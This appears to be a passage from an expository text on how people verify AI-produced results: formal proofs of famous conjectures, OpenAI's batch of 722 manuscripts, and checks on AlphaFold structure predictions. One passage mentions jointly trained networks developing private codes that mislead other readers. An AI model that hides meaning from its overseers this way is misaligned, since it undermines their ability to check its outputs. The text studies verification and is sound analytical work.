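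Careful refereeing can also end without a clear verdict. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that proof assistants could check, which took until 2014.

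When a proof uses a new method, few people besides the method's inventor may be able to judge it. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) distinguishes limited checks that take little effort from checks that require almost as much competence as producing the work. A referee who must first learn a new theory is doing the second kind. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that used a theory he had developed largely alone. Two specialists argued in 2018 that one step failed. Mochizuki rejected their objection, and a journal published the proof in 2021 without ending the dispute.

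Checking a long proof can be slow even without such a dispute. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI assistance. Masullo shared it with other mathematicians months before its announcement in November 2026, and they were still working through it afterwards.

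### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching an infinite speed, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can break down, both as an ordinary write-up and in Lean.

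About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model produced the Navier-Stokes proof. They took 88 hours to find it and another 17 to write and verify it in Lean, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) still described its importance as conditional on further scrutiny.

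The case shows why the exact statement matters. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In A and B, smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. In C and D, a flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. That would settle the prize problem, but someone who read only that fluids can "blow up" might wrongly conclude that they can do so without any force.

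In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed this stronger result in a 79-page paper. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released. Readers can't fully check the proof without it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has been cautious about OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result. Three days after the announcement, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. In December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled.

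### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. At that time, mathematicians had not confirmed the best-known claims.

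About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to a figure from OpenAI's repository cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A company representative said about 50% were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures are not quite consistent, perhaps because they count different things. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

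Errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two had taken from it. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts, but the share with problems may be higher because one day is too short to check the rest. Fakti.bg credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

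Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have let mathematicians see which results a program had checked before they spent time on the others.

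Soon there were more manuscripts than specialists could read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own area, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, Infobae reports. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

Some manuscripts were also badly written. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a senior colleague tried to read one on a problem that had long interested him and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a referee, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). Lee asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one prominent result, and its response described the result as a serious hallucination. That response is weak evidence either way, because readers can't check a model's assessment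 of a proof unless it identifies a faulty step.

In one manuscript, OpenAI argues that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This result follows from the Riemann hypothesis. In November, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that passed independent checks, which established the result but did not show that OpenAI's argument for it is correct.

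### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the inputs at which the zeta function equals 0. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a Lean proof he developed with Anthropic's model Claude. It has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take a person 603 days, with no time to think about any of it.

The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They used several independent checkers so that a bug in one could not by itself let a false proof through. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof to guard against malicious code in the original files, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge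 solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The statement was much easier to check than the proof. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines. It states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there and Lean has to assign it an arbitrary one. A specialist can see that this exclusion doesn't change the hypothesis. The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which people can test by deriving known facts from it.

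Alpöge proved the statement that Mathlib already contained, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Neither he nor Claude could therefore have changed its wording to make the proof easier. Sutherland found that the proof used only the three standard axioms. He also examined whether statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis followed from it, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The same kind of test would expose the faulty statement about twin primes.

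Alpöge does not fully understand the proof himself. He chose the general approach, and Claude supplied key steps in areas where he is not an expert. Hindustan Times reports that he warned his summary of those parts "might make zero sense". By the end of November, mathematicians knew that the proof was correct, but nobody could fully explain why it worked.

### Verified but rootless

Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, call such a result "verified but rootless". They draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that explicit knowledge always rests on *tacit* knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words. A mathematician who has struggled with a problem usually knows more than the proof contains, such as which approaches fail and which step might work elsewhere. When an AI finds the proof, perhaps nobody has this knowledge. People can then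 check the result but struggle to teach, extend or value it.

The mathematician Terence Tao has observed that problems solved by AI often lead to less further work than problems solved by people. The person who prompted the AI may be unable to answer questions or give talks about the solution. Fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and fewer newcomers join the field.

People can check every step of a short proof themselves and still not learn why the result is true or how to find another like it. In July 2026, the Fable AI model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. A student could confirm the counterexample by hand, by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output. Tao still said that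 the construction, presented this way, looked like a "massive miracle", and he wrote an account of it to help himself understand it.

Chuma and colleagues conclude that a proof checker verifies the proof an AI's search produced but does not show why the AI chose one route over another. They propose recording those choices with a special kind of computer memory. Two of the four authors work for a company that sells a version of this memory, and the paper does not test whether such records help mathematicians understand a proof. But the problem they describe does not depend on their solution. So far, the evidence for it is mostly mathematicians' impressions, and a few months may be too short to tell how much work a result will inspire.

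### When a correct result is enough

For many purposes, it is enough to know that a theorem is true. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of it would establish them all, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* points out. The people who rely on those results would not need to understand the proof.

The Miller–Rabin test from an earlier section provides an example. With only a few starting numbers, it gives very strong evidence that a number n is prime, but no proof. But mathematicians showed decades ago that, if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis holds, any n that is not prime fails for at least one starting number up to

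2(ln n)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 600-digit number, this limit is about 3.8 million. A number that passes the test for every starting number up to the limit must therefore be prime. This conclusion depends on the generalized form, which Alpöge's proof covers, so it is no longer conditional. Other methods could already prove that a number is prime, but this example shows how a proof that nobody understands can turn strong evidence into certainty.

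Whether such a proof extends human ability or replaces it depends on the feature being judged. People can now use Lean to judge whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so C⁺ has grown. They depend on a program for this, but they can inspect it, compare it with independent versions and test it on false proofs, which is better than trusting an AI's word. C has not changed, because the proof certifies one theorem and has not yet taught anyone how to judge the next. People still can't judge whether the proof contains an idea that would be useful elsewhere.

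Mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. The Clay Institute took the same view in its December statement, which called the proof formally verified but said that the prize rules rest on two principles, correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. Under those rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, and at least two years must then pass. According to unwire.hk, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft by 22 November that explains the proof's methods to other mathematicians. If such work succeeds, mathematicians will also be able to learn from the certificate.

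People have to keep some mathematical skill even to benefit from certificates. For example, someone who has never worked with primes would struggle to notice that a statement about twin primes is too easy to prove. Osano proposes that students delegate to AI only as much as they can independently verify, and that they learn to construct arguments before delegating them. Osano leaves open whether people must construct arguments before they can check them, or whether this only reflects how universities have taught mathematics.

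### Attaching proofs to other outputs

The same approach could work outside mathematics. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose *proof-carrying output*, in which an AI returns each answer with a proof that a program can check. An authority first publishes a precise rule, φ. Given the input x and the AI's output y, the answer complies if

φ(x, y) = 1

Before acting on an answer, the user has an independent program check the proof. The user then commits to a permanent record of the question, rule, answer, proof, time, and version of the checking program. The record is cryptographically sealed, so the user can keep the proof private until an audit but cannot alter it later. Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars, and recommendations.

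For a tax return, the proof could show that the amount due follows from the taxpayer's documents and the published rule. It would not show that the documents are accurate or that the programmers translated the tax law correctly into φ. Avni and colleagues explicitly leave both problems aside, along with answers in free prose. The permanent record shows who relied on which proof, and when, but it does not correct a faulty rule.

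This limits the method to tasks where someone can write down in advance what makes an answer acceptable. In mathematics, the formal statement specifies this, and specialists can often agree on it. Acceptability is harder to specify for the charity report from an earlier section. A program could check that 199 payments add up to the right total, but whether each served a promised purpose depends on invoices and on what the charity meant by its promises. If R(y) contains features that φ leaves out, a valid proof does not make the output checkable.

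### Turning certificates into readable text

Even a correct certificate may be useless to the person who has to act on it. Compliance officers at a bank, for example, may receive a formal record of how a payment system can move from one state to another and be unable to read it. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, train one small neural network to turn such a certificate, K, into English, and a second to rebuild a certificate, K′, from the English alone. A program then compares the facts in the two:

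soundness = (facts in both K and K′) / (facts in K′)

completeness = (facts in both K and K′) / (facts in K)

Soundness and completeness here measure the text, not a verifier, and correspond to precision and recall in the earlier experiments on access rules. A text that leaves out one of three states in a certificate can have a soundness of 1 but a completeness of only 2/3. Rodriguez and colleagues require soundness but allow the text to omit details, because a full list of states may be harder to follow.

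Rodriguez and colleagues' system scored 90.0% for soundness on 420 test certificates from financial compliance, while the best of 16 combinations of large language models scored 76.1%. The system's best single method of generating text scored 61.7%. The rest of the improvement came from choosing among several methods for each certificate, partly using the comparison program. Because the same program also scores the texts, the 90.0% may be somewhat too high. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that it is a lower bound, since the second network sometimes fails to rebuild a certificate from a faithful text.

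That argument assumes that a text which allows accurate reconstruction also informs a human reader accurately. Dingeto's experiments with descriptions of activations cast doubt on this, because two networks trained together developed private codes that misled anyone else. Rodriguez and colleagues reduce the risk by copying the names of states directly from the certificate and training on example explanations in ordinary English. Testing the text with a separately trained network or asking compliance officers what they understood from it would be a stronger safeguard.

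Reconstruction can miss an error even when the AIs share no private code. Suppose one AI translates the faulty Lean statement about twin primes into English as "there are always two larger primes whose difference, squared, is at most 4". A second AI translates this back into Lean and writes (p − q)² ≤ 4, recovering the original exactly. But the Lean statement does not mean what a mathematician would take the English to mean. Someone who read only the English would approve the wrong theorem, whereas trying the Lean statement on 101 and 211 would reveal the mistake.

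## Checking predicted protein structures

A computer can check a formal proof because the proof consists of steps. An AI system that predicts a protein's shape returns the shape without any steps leading to it. Biologists still rely on such predictions, but for reasons other than being able to check the steps.

### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its chain forms a pocket around an iron-containing molecule, and the pocket's shape lets the iron pick up and release oxygen. Biologists can cheaply read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, but finding its shape is expensive because they usually have to grow a crystal of the protein and analyse how it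 scatters X-rays.

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Its second version, announced in 2020, was the first to do this accurately for most single proteins. AlphaFold also uses a *multiple sequence alignment*, which places similar proteins from different organisms next to each other, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains. Suppose position 40 has a positive charge and position 110 a negative one in most species, but the charges are reversed in a few. A change at one position seems to require a matching change at the other, so the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold combines many such patterns with what it learned from known structures to compute three coordinates for each atom.

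A chain of 300 amino acids has roughly 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen, so its predicted structure consists of about 7,200 coordinates. Software turns these into a picture in which a specialist can recognise helices, sheets and other familiar elements, but the specialist cannot tell from the picture whether the chain really folds this way. The chain could bend into an enormous number of other shapes, and confirming the prediction would mean showing that it does not fold into one of those instead. AlphaZero's queen move was hard to check for the same reason. A shape's stability depends on thousands of small attractions and repulsions that nearly cancel out, and simulating them accurately takes too much computing power for most proteins.

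### Physical plausibility

A program can check that a predicted structure has normal bond lengths and angles, no overlapping atoms, and a chain that twists in ways common in real proteins. MolProbity, a widely used program, combines such checks into one score. These checks test whether a shape is physically possible, but not whether this particular protein takes it.

Predicted structures usually pass checks of their geometry, even when they are wrong. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 102 AlphaFold predictions with experimental data. On average, 98% of the amino acids in the predictions had favoured twists, compared with 97% in the published experimental structures. Only 0.2% of the side chains, the groups of atoms that branch off the main chain, had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the experimental structures. The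 predictions looked slightly more plausible than the experimental structures by these measures, but fitted the data much less well.

In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assessed predictions of single proteins for CASP, a blind test of prediction methods held every two years. They found that MolProbity scores did not correlate with how closely a prediction matched the true structure. Predictions can also be too regular. For one protein with slightly bent helices, most groups predicted longer, straight ones.

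### AlphaFold's own confidence

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score called pLDDT, which estimates how well the prediction has placed it relative to its neighbours. The quantity it estimates is the local distance difference test, or LDDT. To calculate LDDT, researchers take all pairs of atoms that are close together in the true structure and compare their distances with those in the prediction:

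LDDT = (s₀.₅ + s₁ + s₂ + s₄) / 4

Here s₁ is the share of distances that the prediction gets right to within 1 ångström (Å), and the other terms use limits of 0.5, 2 and 4 Å. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about two thirds the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. If a prediction gets 40% of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 60% to within 1 Å, 80% to within 2 Å and all of them to within 4 Å, its LDDT is 0.7, or 70 on a scale of 100.

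Calculating LDDT requires the true structure. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that one part of AlphaFold's network learned to predict LDDT during training, when crystal structures were available for comparison. It then estimates LDDT for new proteins, and this estimate is called pLDDT. Biologists treat a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence and below 50 as very low.

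pLDDT describes only local accuracy. Suppose a protein consists of two compact parts, called domains, joined by a flexible link. AlphaFold may predict each domain correctly but put them at the wrong angle to each other, and every amino acid in both domains could still have a high pLDDT.

A second score, the *predicted aligned error*, covers this case. For each pair of amino acids, AlphaFold estimates how far the first would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were lined up at the second. When these errors are low within each domain but high between domains, a biologist should not rely on the predicted angle between the domains. A chain of 300 amino acids has 90,000 such estimates, which software displays as a coloured square.

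The system that produced the structure also predicts both scores. A biologist cannot confirm the scores from the structure, so they are useful only to the extent that they have been accurate in the past.

### Agreement with related sequences

A biologist can also use the alignment to count the related sequences and check whether positions that touch in the prediction tend to change together across species. This tests whether evolutionary evidence supports particular contacts, but not whether the protein differs from its relatives, for example by having a bent helix where they have a straight one. The alignment is also not independent evidence, because AlphaFold used it to make the prediction.

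A lack of related sequences is a warning that a predicted structure may be wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that predictions were generally better for proteins with many varied relatives, although AlphaFold can predict a few proteins well without any. Antibodies are a particular problem because an immune system develops a new one within weeks, so the antibody and its target have no history of matching changes. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* notes that AlphaFold 2 is less accurate in such cases.

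### Comparing predictions with experiments

In X-ray crystallography, researchers use scattered X-rays to calculate an *electron density map*, which shows where the atoms are, and build a model that fits it. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of a protein and combine images of them into a similar map. Either method can test the predicted fold and, if the map is clear enough, the positions of individual side chains. The protein's shape may differ under other conditions, such as when a drug binds to it.

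For their comparison, Terwilliger and colleagues recalculated the density maps without using the published models. They did use AlphaFold predictions, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The table shows the distance between the predicted position of each amino acid's central carbon atom and its position in the published model. The last row compares pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

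| AlphaFold's confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal forms of one protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row suggests that some of the large errors at high confidence reflect real flexibility. But even the most confident predictions differed from the experimental structures about twice as much as two crystal forms differ from each other.

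Drug design often depends on the side chains. Where AlphaFold's confidence was at least 70, 20% of its predicted side chains differed substantially from the published model, and 7% clearly contradicted the density map. For pairs of crystal forms, these figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold did no better on the amino acids that researchers had singled out in their papers, where 53 of 733 (7%) contradicted the map.

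The confidence scores are informative, but a cut-off misses many errors. In this sample, 86% of the amino acids had a pLDDT above 90. The published percentages imply that a biologist who trusted only those amino acids would still accept about two thirds of the positions that were off by more than 2 Å and reject about 11% of the rest, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8. The cut-off would probably catch a larger share of errors in human proteins, where only 36% of amino acids have a pLDDT above 90.

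Researchers can also test a prediction by using it to interpret X-ray data. X-ray detectors record the brightness of each scattered ray but not its phase, which researchers also need to calculate the map. A good enough guess at the structure can supply the missing phases. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold's predictions did this for 208 of 215 recent structures whose phases researchers had found by experiment. The method typically needs a guess accurate to about 1.5 Å, so this is good evidence that the predictions had the right overall shape.

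Experimental structures contain errors too. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that an assessor suggested possible improvements to three experimental structures, based on comparing predictions with experimental maps.

### What blind tests show

CASP prevents predictors from fitting their methods to known answers. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have not yet published, the organisers release the sequences, and research groups submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

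CASP16, the 2024 round, had 110 participating research groups. Yuan and colleagues found that at least one submission had the right fold for every single-protein target. But accuracy had hardly improved since 2022. They matched the two rounds for difficulty and found that the best predictions averaged 80.8 out of 100 in 2022 and 81.0 in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most single-protein predictions are now about as close to the experimental structures as experimental uncertainty allows.

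Groups had trouble identifying the best of their own predictions. Each group could submit five per target, ranked by confidence. Choosing at random would identify the best of five 20% of the time, and many of the leading groups did only slightly better. The most successful group picked its best prediction for 30 of 74 targets (41%). The choice matters little when the five are nearly identical, but for some targets only a few of the submitted structures were right.

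Results were worse for complexes, which consist of several molecules bound together. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets were very difficult, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they recognize, and that each group predicted only about a quarter of these difficult targets correctly. Complexes remain difficult for AlphaFold 3, which appeared in 2024. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson (2025) found it slightly better than AlphaFold 2 for complexes, but the advantage disappeared when groups generated very many AlphaFold 2 predictions and chose among them. AlphaFold 3 did provide better confidence estimates.

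CASP's organisers wrote in *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* that the 2024 results suggested a plateau, and they designed the 2026 round around the remaining weaknesses. The first results came out at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. A ranking doesn't show whether any method is accurate enough to replace an experiment.

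Laboratories can test only a tiny share of predicted structures, and the number of predictions keeps growing. AlphaFold's public database contains more than 200 million, according to *Fold or flop*, and its maintainers added almost two million predicted complexes in 2026. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes another large collection from ESMFold2, an open-source system.

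### Where confident predictions fail

AlphaFold's predictions often change too little when a sequence changes. If a mutation replaces one of a protein's 300 amino acids, the related sequences AlphaFold uses remain almost the same, so it may predict the original shape even if the mutation would disrupt that shape.

Cutting a protein short can cause the same problem. One CASP16 target was a piece of a bird virus protein that contained one whole domain and part of the next. Most groups predicted that the partial domain would form a long helix, as it probably does in the complete protein. In the experiment, it folded back and joined a sheet in the first domain. Only a few predictions were right. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the cut itself changed the shape.

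Some proteins have more than one shape. In one CASP16 complex, two parts of a protein touched in some copies of the chain but not in others, so no single predicted structure could be right for every copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that predictions of alternative shapes are usually not very accurate, though CASP has tested few of them.

Some protein regions are *disordered*, meaning they have no stable shape. AlphaFold 2 usually gives these a low pLDDT, but a low score can also mean that a region has a definite shape that AlphaFold failed to find. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* warns that AlphaFold 3 may predict false folded structure in regions where AlphaFold 2 produced an obviously unrealistic tangle, which would make disorder harder to notice.

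Specialists can sometimes catch a mistake because they know something about the protein that the prediction doesn't reflect. In CASP16, automatic methods tended to predict a bend in a long fibre from the tail of a virus. One team knew that such fibres are normally straight, so it predicted the fibre in three overlapping segments, each of which came out straight, and joined them. This correction relied on a feature that the specialists could judge and the model could produce. Specialists have no such knowledge about most features of a fold.

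### Explaining why a model predicted a structure

Researchers have begun to study the internal features of protein models, often with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A researcher can then look for a feature that is active mainly on helices, for example.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to the language model inside ESMFold, a system that predicts structures without an alignment. Earlier studies had suggested that such language models mostly memorise and retrieve patterns of amino acids that change together, but had not shown that these patterns cause the predictions. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) examines a later part of ESMFold that turns the language model's output into a structure.

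An internal feature is easy to mislabel. Helices often end near the amino acid proline, so a feature that seems to detect helix ends may only detect proline. *Structure, Not Sequence* includes a control for features that only track the type of amino acid.

Changing an internal feature gives stronger evidence of what it does. *FoldSAE* (2025) steers RFdiffusion, a model that designs new proteins, towards chosen properties this way. If changing a feature produces more helices, the feature affects the design. But the experiment doesn't show that a real protein would fold as designed.

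Even a faithful explanation of why a model made a prediction does not let a biologist verify the prediction either. Suppose an internal feature shows that ESMFold placed positions 40 and 110 together because they change together in related proteins. The biologist can confirm the pattern in an alignment, but this is the same check as before, with the same limits. The explanation could still help them judge when to be careful. For instance, if the model relied on a pattern from complete proteins, they should be wary of its prediction for a shortened one.

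### A decomposed explanation of one prediction

One of the 102 proteins in the study by Terwilliger and colleagues, entry 7vgm in the Protein Data Bank, shows how far a decomposed explanation can go. Suppose a biologist wants to design a drug that binds to the arginine (a type of amino acid) at position 32, and needs to know whether its side chain points where AlphaFold put it. The explanation could consist of these claims:

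| Claim | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold received the right sequence | Compare it with the laboratory's record | Whether the record is right |
| The predicted shape is physically possible | Run MolProbity | Whether the protein takes this shape |
| Related proteins support the contacts around position 32 | Examine the alignment | Whether this protein differs from its relatives |
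| The main chain at position 32 is within 2 Å of its true position | Look up how often predictions with the same pLDDT were right | Whether this prediction is an exception |
| The side chain points in the predicted direction | Obtain a density map | Whether it moves under other conditions |
| It still points that way when the drug binds | Obtain a density map with the drug present | Whether the same holds in a living cell |

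The biologist can check the first three claims directly. The fourth relies on past performance, and checking the last two requires an experiment. The first four claims also don't establish the fifth without a further step, because all four could be true while the side chain points the wrong way.

For this protein, the experiment contradicted the prediction. The predicted side chain was 3.9 Å from the one in the published model. The map's density was 2.8 standard deviations above its average at the atoms of the published side chain, but only 0.1 above it at the atoms of the predicted one. AlphaFold's confidence in this amino acid was at least 70.

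A cheaper experiment may be enough for some claims. To test whether two domains lie close together, a laboratory can add a chemical that links amino acids only if they are within a certain distance of each other. The result could rule out a wrong arrangement of the domains, though it would not determine the whole structure. An explanation broken into separate claims can help a biologist choose which one to test this way.

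### Certificates and track records

A density map acts as a certificate because it supports a claim about one protein under particular conditions. AlphaFold's confidence scores offer a *track record* of how often similar predictions have been right. A track record is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the results, so that about 70% of the predictions given a 70% probability are right.

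The raw scores are not calibrated in this sense. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, studied ipTM, a score between 0 and 1 for how well AlphaFold has predicted the contact between two proteins. A prediction can be judged right by different standards. Researchers commonly measure its match with experiment on a scale called DockQ, where 0.23 counts as acceptable, 0.49 as medium and 0.80 as high quality. Biologists often read an ipTM of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right, but fewer predictions pass as the standard rises, so one number cannot be the probability of meeting each standard.

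For a score s and a standard t, Sagadinov and colleagues therefore estimated

P(DockQ ≥ t | s)

which is the probability that a prediction with score s meets standard t. They used past predictions with known answers to fit a curve for each standard, requiring only that the probability never falls as the score rises. On new cases of the same kind, the estimates closely matched the share of predictions that passed.

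The curves did not transfer well to a different set of 304 complexes. For the two lower standards, a curve fitted to the original set was less accurate than the raw score. About 30 complexes from the new set were enough to fit better curves. But predictions of the same complex tend to share mistakes, so a laboratory needs results for different complexes rather than more predictions of one.

The probabilities also apply only if the two proteins bind to each other. Sagadinov and colleagues tested only known complexes, because DockQ compares a prediction with the real structure. A biologist looking for new partners of a protein would first have to establish that a pair binds.

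A calibrated track record is enough for some decisions. If a laboratory picks 50 predicted complexes that each have a 60% chance of being acceptable, it can expect about 30 to be acceptable and budget accordingly. But it does not know which 30, so to develop a drug against one of them, it needs a certificate for that one.

Under the earlier definition, a biologist can check the claim that 90% of past predictions with a given score were accurate. Inferring from them that this prediction is accurate is outside C, because nothing in the structure shows whether it is wrong, as 10% of the past predictions were. The track record can still justify relying on the prediction when a mistake would do little harm, and it improves as biologists learn which kinds of protein to treat separately.

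Keeping a track record requires new experiments, because a new version of AlphaFold may make different mistakes and a new kind of protein may need its own curve. CASP depends on laboratories that still determine structures and will withhold the results for a few months. If laboratories stopped determining structures because predictions seemed good enough, biologists would still get confidence scores but could no longer check them for new kinds of protein.
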